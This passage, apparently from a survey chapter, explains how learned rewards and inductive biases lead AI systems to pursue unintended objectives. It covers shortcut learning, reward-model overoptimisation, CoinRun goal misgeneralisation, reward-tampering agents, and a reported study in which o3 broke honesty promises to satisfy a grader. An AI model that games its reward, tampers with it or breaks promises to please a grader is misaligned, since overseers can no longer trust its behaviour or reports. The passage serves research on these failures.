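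The architecture also affects which function training picks. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes a network that stores each weight as a difference of two squares, u² − v². It can represent the same linear functions as the ordinary model, but if all the u's and v's start at the same tiny value, training approaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In this example, that is (0, 0.5), which gives the apricot no value. This happens because a squared parameter grows in proportion to its own size, so a small lead compounds. Suppose the squares start at one millionth. By the time the button's weight has grown 500,000-fold to 0.5, the apricot's has grown only by the square root of that, about 700-fold, and is still below 0.001. If the u's and v's start at very large values instead, the same network finds (0.2, 0.4).

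| Model | Final weights | Apricot alone | Button alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, features 1 and 2, start at (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Linear, features 2 and 1, start at (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Linear, features 1 and 2, start at (0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weights stored as squares, features 1 and 2, tiny start | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

All four models predict the training reward perfectly. In each, the two scores add up to 1 because a linear model adds the contributions of its features. A linear model therefore can't represent the candidates "A and B", which would give both cases 0, or "A or B", which would give both 1. A neural network with a hidden layer could represent all four candidates.

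Nobody has an equally exact rule for such networks. Vardi reports a proof that no useful formula like "smallest weights" describes which perfect fit training will find, even for a single neuron with the common ReLU activation, which turns negative values into zero. For realistic networks, most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Neural networks and simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that map a string of seven bits to a single bit. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If a network trains on 64 of the inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

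The researchers gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time, to estimate how likely each function was before training. A function's probability fell exponentially with its complexity, measured by the compressed length of its list of 128 outputs. Training then acted much like Bayes' rule with these probabilities as the prior, so among the functions that fit the data, these probabilities largely determined which one the network learned.

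Mingard and colleagues also weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which made the network much worse at learning simple functions. It still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this was too little to offset the greater number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. With the narrower range, the preference and the growth in number nearly cancelled out. Both networks did badly on very complex target functions. The researchers found similar patterns in networks that classify small images, although those networks were too large for the full calculation.

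The network with the strong preference most often found a function simpler than the target. This bias makes a network less likely to learn the intended objective when a simpler function also fits.

In the apricot example, simplicity alone does not favour A or B if each is a single input. The inputs to a network with random weights are interchangeable, so "copy the first input" and "copy the second input" are equally probable. The two differ in simplicity only when the network must compute them from other inputs, such as camera pixels. Recognising an apricot from any angle then takes a more complex function than checking whether a light on the button is on.

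### Which features a network learns first

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained networks on images that each combined two pictures. In one class, a handwritten 0 appeared with a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 appeared with a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, so a network could use the digit, the vehicle or both. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change its answers. The result was the same with larger networks and with several techniques meant to make networks more robust.

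Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature that can be confused in such experiments. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They created data with two features and varied both properties. When each feature indicated the right answer 90 per cent of the time, networks preferred the one with the larger scale. When one feature was 64 times larger but correct only 85 per cent of the time, networks still relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, and this excess was greater in deeper networks.

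Linear models showed little of this bias because Hermann and colleagues' two features sometimes conflicted. Those cases determine how much weight each feature should get, and a linear model can compensate for a feature's scale. In the example with the button, the apricot and the button never conflicted, so nothing in the data corrected for the button's larger size. Scale affected the networks even though their data included conflicts.

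In pictures, a feature can be more available simply because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and it relied too much on the larger shape. In photographs of birds, the classifier relied too much on the background. When they reduced the background's area or removed its colour, the classifier got better at recognising birds against misleading backgrounds.

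*Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models develop during training, summarises evidence that networks first learn differences between class averages, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and later more complicated patterns. Networks also tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. But the paper suggests that networks may actually prefer frequent patterns, which would look like a preference for simple ones if the frequent patterns in nature and in our data sets also happen to be simple. In that case, a rare sign that the button was stuck would gain no advantage from being simple.

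### Is the simpler function the intended one?

Mingard and colleagues suggest that networks do well on scientific problems because their bias toward simplicity matches a deep property of the natural world. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* takes nearly the opposite view of hard problems. It argues that problems such as vision, which took evolution millions of years to solve, probably have no trivial solution, so a simple function that seems to work probably relies on a superficial feature.

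The evidence for these views comes from different kinds of test. Mingard and colleagues tested networks on new inputs that followed the same rule as the training data, and a preference for simplicity clearly helped. But a function that values the button would also pass such a test, as long as the button and the apricot still occur together.

Which function is simpler also varies by task. Cohen's chess program could describe winning in far fewer terms than it would need to describe the computer that registers a win. For a robot that has only pixels, the light on the button is simpler than the fruit. If its designers added an input that read "apricot: yes" or "apricot: no", the fruit would be simpler. Researchers also disagree about what simplicity means. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several measures that are not equivalent, including how rapidly a function varies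 and how many flat pieces make it up. Armstrong and Mindermann's results likewise depended on the programming language.

The amount of data can also change which function is picked. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of the function plus whatever it fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, while the intended function takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the intended function gives the shorter total description after about 3,100 examples. In tests on partly artificial data, networks switched between features in the order this theory predicts.

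If the shortcut is never wrong in training, however, the learner has no errors to correct and keeps the shortcut. Even after a million pictures of apricots with the button down, the button would still be the shorter explanation. More data can even lead the learner away from the intended function. Suppose "there is an apricot" is the simple function, but the person pressing the button overlooks apricots in shadow. With few examples, the learner would do best to treat these cases as noise, but with many, it would fit the data better by learning the more complicated function "the person can see an apricot". Kasetty and colleagues similarly find that limiting the data can stop a learner from picking up complex but unreliable cues.

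### What pretraining has already taught the model

Reward models for language usually start from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. That earlier training determines which features are easy to use, much as it moved the starting weights in the linear example. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that networks tend to favour the features they learn first, and that training a network on the harder of two features beforehand narrows the gap between them.

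Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found the same kind of influence in reward models themselves. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. One developer had trained two reward models on the same human preferences, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those based on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The underlying language models already showed this difference before preference training.

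The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical settings and data. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but in the run they followed most closely, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. They needed roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of the gap. When they started from a third model, Alibaba's Qwen, a gap between it and the other two remained even after 100,000 comparisons.

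One-word answers are a narrow test. The result is still informative because probably few of the comparisons had much to do with the greatest thing in the world, so the reward models relied on what they already contained. The experiment does not show whether a pretrained reward model would value apricots or button presses. Pretraining on text probably makes both "apricot" and "what a person would approve of" easy features to use.

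### Low training error and high regret

An agent that maximises a learned reward looks for the situations where the predicted reward is highest, and these may be unlike anything in the training data. The linear model with weights (0.2, 0.4) has no training error. But if the agent finds a second button of the same kind and presses both, the button feature is 4 and the model predicts a reward of 1.6, more than the 1 it predicts for an apricot with one press. If the designers value one apricot on the plate at 1 and button presses at 0, an agent that chooses the two presses produces an outcome worth 0 to them instead of 1.

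The same thing can happen when the training data include the bad case, but only rarely. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple version in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Suppose a planning model choosing what to put on the plate picks a real apricot 999 times in 1,000 and a wax one once. The true reward is 0 for real fruit and −1 for wax. The reward model correctly gives real fruit 0 but gives wax 1. Its average squared error over the planning model's usual plans looks excellent, at 0.001 × 2² = 0.004.

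Training against a reward model usually includes a penalty for departing from the original model. The ideal result under this penalty is the original probability of each plan multiplied by exp(β × predicted reward) and then rescaled, where β measures how hard the training optimises. Raising β from 5 to 10 increases how often the model chooses wax from 13 to 96 per cent, so the optimisation concentrates on the one error that hardly affected the average.

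Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a general limit on the damage:

regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var(h − r)

Here h is the true reward, r is the learned reward, and the variance measures how much the error varies over the plans that people labelled. The coverage factor, C, is the largest ratio between a plan's probability after optimisation and its probability among the labelled plans, taken over all plans and every reward function on the straight line between r and h. In the example, the probability of wax rises from 0.1 per cent to about 96 per cent, so C is about 957 and the limit is 5 × 957 × 0.004, or about 19. The actual regret, including the penalty, is about 1.6. The theorem guarantees a small regret only if the error and the coverage factor are both small enough. It does not predict that a small error will cause a large regret, but the wax apricot shows what can go wrong when the coverage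 factor is large.

Labelling more of the model's usual plans is an inefficient way to correct the reward model. Suppose there are 100 kinds of wax fruit, which together make up one plan in 1,000, and each label corrects the reward model for only one kind. According to one theorem, even after 71,000 labels there is a 95 per cent probability that the trained model would choose wax at least 72 per cent of the time at β = 10. If people instead label plans that some plausible reward function would make common, about 1,540 labels are enough to correct every kind with the same 95 per cent probability. The example is deliberately harsh, since a real reward model would learn something about one wax fruit from another. The second method assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the learned one, which designers usually can't check. But in experiments on writing clinical notes and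 on flattery, labels chosen this way reduced exploitation of the reward model's errors, while labels for the model's usual outputs did not.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a related result for rewards learned from comparisons. They construct a choice between four actions in which an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the data contain. The standard estimate approaches the true reward along the directions that the comparisons cover, but an action may have the highest estimate because it won a few comparisons by chance.

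Their remedy is a pessimistic agent, like the cautious one Cohen designed, which judges each action by its lowest plausible reward. Suppose 1,000 ratings put one action at 0.70, give or take 0.03, and two ratings put another at 0.90, give or take 0.50. An agent that uses only the estimates chooses the second action. A pessimistic agent compares 0.67 with 0.40 and chooses the first. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the pessimistic agent's shortfall shrinks towards zero as the data grow. In the apricot case, such an agent would choose an apricot together with a button press, the only combination its data support.

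### How far a learned reward can take the agent

Optimising a learned reward often helps before it hurts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a handful of outputs, including two rare, bad ones that the reward model overrates. The average true reward starts at 0.31, rises to about 0.67 as optimisation gets stronger, and then falls to 0.40. Drawing many outputs and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward gives a similar curve, peaking at 0.68 and then falling towards 0.10. At first, this method mostly replaces poor outputs with good ones, but with enough draws, an overrated output is almost always drawn and chosen. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a limit on the method's regret that grows with the reward model's largest error, not its average error.

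Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how strongly it makes sense to optimise a reward model that has learned from M comparisons. They measure the strength of optimisation by K, the divergence between the new model's outputs and the original model's. In their theory, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

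Optimising beyond K ≈ log M therefore brings no further gain and risks exploiting errors. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the agent can move twice as far from the original model, but the gain rises by only about 41 per cent. The formula closely matched experiments in which small reward models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments used a large reward model in place of people, so they do not cover mistakes that people make.

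However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a reward model can rank some behaviours wrongly without harming training, and that such errors can even improve it. A common training method can get stuck on mediocre outputs, so an error that lowers their scores might help. Conversely, a reward model that ranks everything correctly can still train an agent slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the agent usually produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the spread of these scores was a good predictor of improvement in true reward, while accuracy alone sometimes was not.

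## Experiments on which objective a trained system learns

To find out which of two objectives a system has learned, researchers can train it where both require the same actions and then test it where they require different ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. The system must also stay competent in the test, because if it fails early, for example by falling into a pit, its behavior doesn't show which objective it was pursuing.

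### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations of what they call goal misgeneralisation in agents controlled by neural networks. An agent with this problem keeps its abilities in a new situation but earns little of the intended reward, because it acts as if it were pursuing something else. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

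An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so the raw success rate can mislead. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The gap may reflect only the trained agent's skill at staying alive, rather than a weak preference for coins. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real one less often than that, so the coin may have influenced its behaviour somewhat.

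Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent miss it far less often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level could find coins anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues found the problem harder to remove in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. They had trained the agent with the cheese in the top right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner during training, the agent still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

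In the keys-and-chests task, the agent collects keys in a maze, uses one key to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck, while test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. It had learned to treat a means as an end, as the agent on the ladder did in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but here the reward was correct throughout and involved no human judgment.

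### How many exceptions it takes

The share of training levels that must separate the two goals varies between environments, so the 2 per cent in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar mazes and varied this share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner kept going to the corner until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The maze with keys and chests also needed about 10 per cent. In the third maze, where the rival goal was a dish that usually lay under the cheese, 1 per cent was enough.

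Rare exceptions may not help, because an agent can fail on all of them and still score well enough for training to stop. Suppose the best possible return on every level is 1, and 1 per cent of levels have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, so if training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best average, it can stop with this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal in deployment. Whether training finds that policy depends on inductive bias, so the theorem does not predict it.

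The proposed remedy is to train against the worst case instead of the average. An adversary picks the levels where the agent has the most regret, and the agent trains on those. The corner-seeking agent has no regret on ordinary levels but a regret of up to 1 on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary picks those levels however rare they are. An agent with near-minimal worst-case regret therefore cannot be ignoring the cheese.

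Real adversaries fall short of this ideal because they have to find the levels and estimate the regret. The methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested include one that stores and replays high-regret levels, and a more advanced one that also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. When the second method could calculate the best possible return exactly, it remained robust in all three mazes, even with only 1 separating level in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best return from the agent's own record, it did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training did. Chests were scarce in the levels that mattered, so the agent rarely scored well there by luck, and the adversary underestimated the regret.

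The method also needs the reward to be correct on the levels that separate the goals. The reward meets this condition in the cheese case, but in the apricot and button case, the adversary would select situations with no apricots and train the agent to press the button.

### What earlier training leaves behind

In the experiments above, each agent was trained on one task. Current AI systems are trained in several stages with different objectives, and Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what remains of the earlier objectives. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. Finally, they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

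The agents chose between two objects fairly consistently, although nothing in training determined what they should do with two. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Features of the first object kept their value after training on the second, even when the second object did not share them.

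Brown and Young explain much of this with a small model. Each feature contributes to an object's value, and training on an object raises its value to a fixed target. Features the network picks up more easily get a larger share of the increase, much as the larger feature did in the linear model of the apricot and the button. Suppose the target is 5 and shape gets four times as much of any increase as colour.

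| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross | Red ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

At the start of the second stage, a red ring is already worth 1 because it is red. Training only has to add 4, and it adds 3.2 to the value of the ring shape and 0.8 to the value of red. Nothing lowers the value of crosses, so the agent ends up preferring the red cross to the red ring it has just been trained to find, and would choose the cross about 69 per cent of the time. The ring shape is also worth less than it would have been without the first stage.

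The full model also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 parameters, and Brown and Young used it to describe 298 agents whose networks have 4.8 million parameters each. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order seems to matter less than which objects the agent has trained on.

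It is less clear how far these regularities carry over. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. Both groups used convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and the same training algorithm, yet got opposite results. A rule such as "networks prefer shape" is therefore not enough to predict an agent's goal, even in a maze.

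Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes fine-tuning checkpoints from different points in pretraining on the same insecure code. Some checkpoints became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect switched direction repeatedly as pretraining went on. Brown and Young's smooth arithmetic does not predict such reversals. One conjecture in the 2026 paper is that the representations behind this kind of generalisation can suddenly break or recover.

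*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates two objectives in a language model without changing its task. The experiment used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Researchers trained copies further on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. The models then did coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

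The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A model that followed the leadership's preferences would have done the opposite. This is a stronger test than moving a coin, because the situation stays the same and only the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and the leadership prefers change. Those beliefs strongly affected its behaviour. The results are consistent both with a model that wants reward and with one that treats the grader as the best authority on what the task requires.

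### Reward models that pass their tests

In CoinRun, the agent received the right reward but learned the wrong goal. A reward model trained on people's preferences can instead give the wrong reward, even when it predicts those preferences well. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons in three robot tasks. They then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

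| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training could have caused the agents' low success rates. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues scored both sets of agents with the learned reward. The unsuccessful agents scored higher in every task, so they had learned to optimize that reward.

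The feeding task shows how the error arises. Nearly all the recorded movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Suppose one candidate reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth, while another rises as the spoon moves further back. Both give −10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth and 0 when it is at the mouth. At 10 centimetres past the mouth, the first gives −10 and the second gives +10. The reward model had learned something like the second, and the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head.

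In the reaching task, the reward model's inputs also included the speed of the robot's joints, which had nothing to do with the true reward but happened to be slightly higher in good examples. The trained robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly rated a folded arm below a successful reach, but its training data included no arm spinning at that speed. Removing such distracting inputs greatly improved reaching but did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position is a relevant input that the model used incorrectly.

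Tien and colleagues also removed the food from the reward model's inputs, which still included the spoon. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate at feeding fell from 97 to 4 per cent. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food. The failure therefore came from the reward model, which could not learn what the task was without observing the whole state.

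Noise in the comparisons also made results worse. The identification theorems show that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones, but they assume unlimited data. With Tien and colleagues' finite data, reward models trained on some kinds of noisy choices scored at least as well on new comparisons as those trained on perfect choices, but produced far worse behaviour. A reward model's accuracy on comparisons like those in its training data is therefore a poor guide to the behaviour that optimising it will produce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, draws the same conclusion for language models.

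### Asking several reward models

If many reward functions fit the data, an obvious precaution is to train several reward models and combine their scores. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests this with evaluators from four families of language models (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). Each evaluator judged a model's solutions to problems, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but the trained model still learned patterns of reasoning that led most evaluators to accept wrong solutions. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so the panel was not fully independent. Still, the evaluators shared weaknesses that training could exploit, even though different developers had built them.

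In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each run, for a total of 25 per task and model size. The 25 performed almost equally well on familiar data. At the largest size, for example, they agreed with people's choices between summaries 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

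Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to choose the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the original model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90 per cent for an ensemble from five different runs. The larger model was trained on the same preferences as the models it evaluated, so it may have shared some of their errors. When a separate language model judged the results of reinforcement learning instead, it found more cases where further training made the outputs worse.

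Some failures affected every member of the ensemble. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50 per cent. In the human data, only about 8 per cent of answers were lists, and the share was similar among preferred and rejected answers. These figures don't suggest that people like lists, but three of the five reward models, and the ensemble as a whole, pushed the trained model towards them. Training for good summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong.

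*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on an ensemble of reward models approaches training on the true reward as the ensemble grows, provided the models' errors are independent and average to zero. If the models share a bias, training approaches the result of using the biased reward instead. Suppose a wax apricot is worth 0, and each model overrates it by 0.6 plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging 16 models cuts the typical size of the independent error to 0.1 but leaves the shared error at 0.6. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement would not reliably help either. If the independent errors were only about 0.05, all the models would rate the wax at about 0.6, so the penalty would be almost zero.

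Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this happens because optimisation moves a model's outputs away from the boundary between good and bad examples. Ensembles express uncertainty well near that boundary, but far from the data their members may all extrapolate in the same way. Pretraining is one source of this shared extrapolation, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models built from the same pretrained model inherit values from it.

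### The robot and the lava

An agent can also keep several candidate objectives without training several networks. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. The designer expects dirt paths and grass, prefers dirt, and never thinks about lava. When the robot encounters lava, it may drive straight through if it takes the written reward literally, because that reward does not penalize lava.

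Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. If w lists the true value of each kind of terrain, the probability that the designer would write a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × w · φ)

Here φ counts how much of each terrain a robot would cross in the training environment if it followed the written reward, w · φ is the true value of doing so, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero for every reward the designer might have written. The written reward is therefore no evidence about the value of lava, and Bayes' rule leaves the robot's prior about it unchanged.

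Suppose the target is worth 20 and each square of dirt is worth −1. The straight route crosses two squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour crosses eight squares of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or 10.

| Value of a lava square | Straight route | Detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −2 | 12 |
| 0 | 18 | 12 |
| 10 | 38 | 12 |
| Average | 18 | 12 |
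| Worst case | −2 | 12 |

Uncertainty about the reward is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava, because the route through it still has the higher average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the detour.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small maps. In one version, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every terrain in training, but in the test, lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. A robot that followed the designer's written reward literally could go to the lava. A robot using the method was more cautious and went to the target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no label for lava. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava if the written reward was a simple function of those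 measurements. All the methods did much worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every reward under one candidate changes which candidate looks worst. If the robot measures each action's reward relative to staying where it is, staying put scores 0 under every candidate, and the robot will move only if moving is better under all of them. If it measures rewards relative to some other action, it will favour that action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the average terrain from training, probably because the test maps were similar. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, including taking the worst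 case for each state or for a whole route.

### When caution fails

The cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would drive around even a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The robot would then need to know when to ask, and disagreement between reward models may be a poor guide. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022), in which asking people about the comparisons where an ensemble was most uncertain worked no better than asking about random ones. Eisenstein and colleagues report one explanation, that all the members of that ensemble came from the same pretrained model.

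A cautious robot may miss a pot of gold, but it at least stays safe. The more serious failure is when the candidate rewards agree and are all wrong. If the robot's camera cannot tell lava from dirt, every candidate that depends on the camera picture gives them the same value. The worst case for the straight route is then a short drive over dirt, so the cautious robot takes that route. Caution protects the robot only from possibilities that at least one candidate represents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot be expected to work unless at least one candidate is close to the true reward. They also assume a simple model of the designer's mistakes and leave systematic mistakes to later work.

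Caution at one stage of training may not last into the next. A common precaution is to keep a model close to its original behaviour while it learns from stored data, assuming that it will then behave more safely when it learns from new experience. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, for reasoning models rewarded by an ensemble of three small reward models, more conservative training at first led to more reward hacking later. Similarly, when Tien and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the training data, the robot found ways to exploit the penalty too and performed even worse.

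### From behaviour to an objective

"Go to the end of the level" is only one description of what the CoinRun agent does. In training, the coin lay next to a wall, so the agent might have been looking for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time went through it and kept moving right. This fits "move right" better than "go to the wall", but it also fits other objectives, such as "get away from the start".

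The same network also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They peaked just before the agent passed through the wall, yet the agent kept going. So the critic assigned high value to the wall, the part that chose the actions moved right, and neither had learned to value the coin. Byrnes's account of continual learners assumes that a learned value function determines which plans go ahead. In this design the critic only shapes training, so predicting the agent's behavior from the critic's estimates would have given the wrong answer.

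Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to judge whether behaviour is goal-directed. They compare how probable a path would be if it came from an agent seeking one of a set of goals with how probable it would be if it came from a "device" that only reacts to what is in front of it. On a small grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be was about 8 million times as probable for the agent as for the device. A path that wandered until it happened on a memorised route was more probable for the device. The researchers had scripted these paths to imitate success and failure, so the test shows that the measure works on clear cases. In large environments, it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals, and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

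Behavioural tests, like inverse reinforcement learning, always leave several candidate objectives, but examining a system's internal activity can add another kind of evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that has to reach a goal square on a grid. Researchers could decode a rough map from the model's internal activity, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. But the model would need to represent the goal square whether its objective was to reach the square, follow its instructions or get a high score. To tell these objectives apart, researchers would have to find out what the model uses the map for, and then test the model where each objective leads to a different square.

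## Experiments in which agents can alter their own reward

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes could not change their reward. Researchers have also trained agents that could, and many neglected their task. Sometimes the policy that earns the most reward involves tampering, so even a perfect learner would wirehead. In other cases, doing the task would earn more reward, but the agent never learns to do it. A better learning algorithm could fix only these cases.

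### A limited reward and a reset action

Metoyer's key-and-door experiment is a case where the task pays more. Besides reaching the goal, the agent has three needs to satisfy: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows slowly, and falls when the agent satisfies it. The agent's total drive is

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

At each step, the agent's reward is the amount by which D falls, or a penalty if D rises. One of its seven actions resets all three needs to zero.

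At the start D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so an immediate reset earns 0.75. Further resets can't add to this. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, all three reach 0.25 after 40 steps, and D is 0.1875. The agent has lost 0.1875 in small penalties along the way, and a second reset only returns that amount. Over a whole episode of n steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

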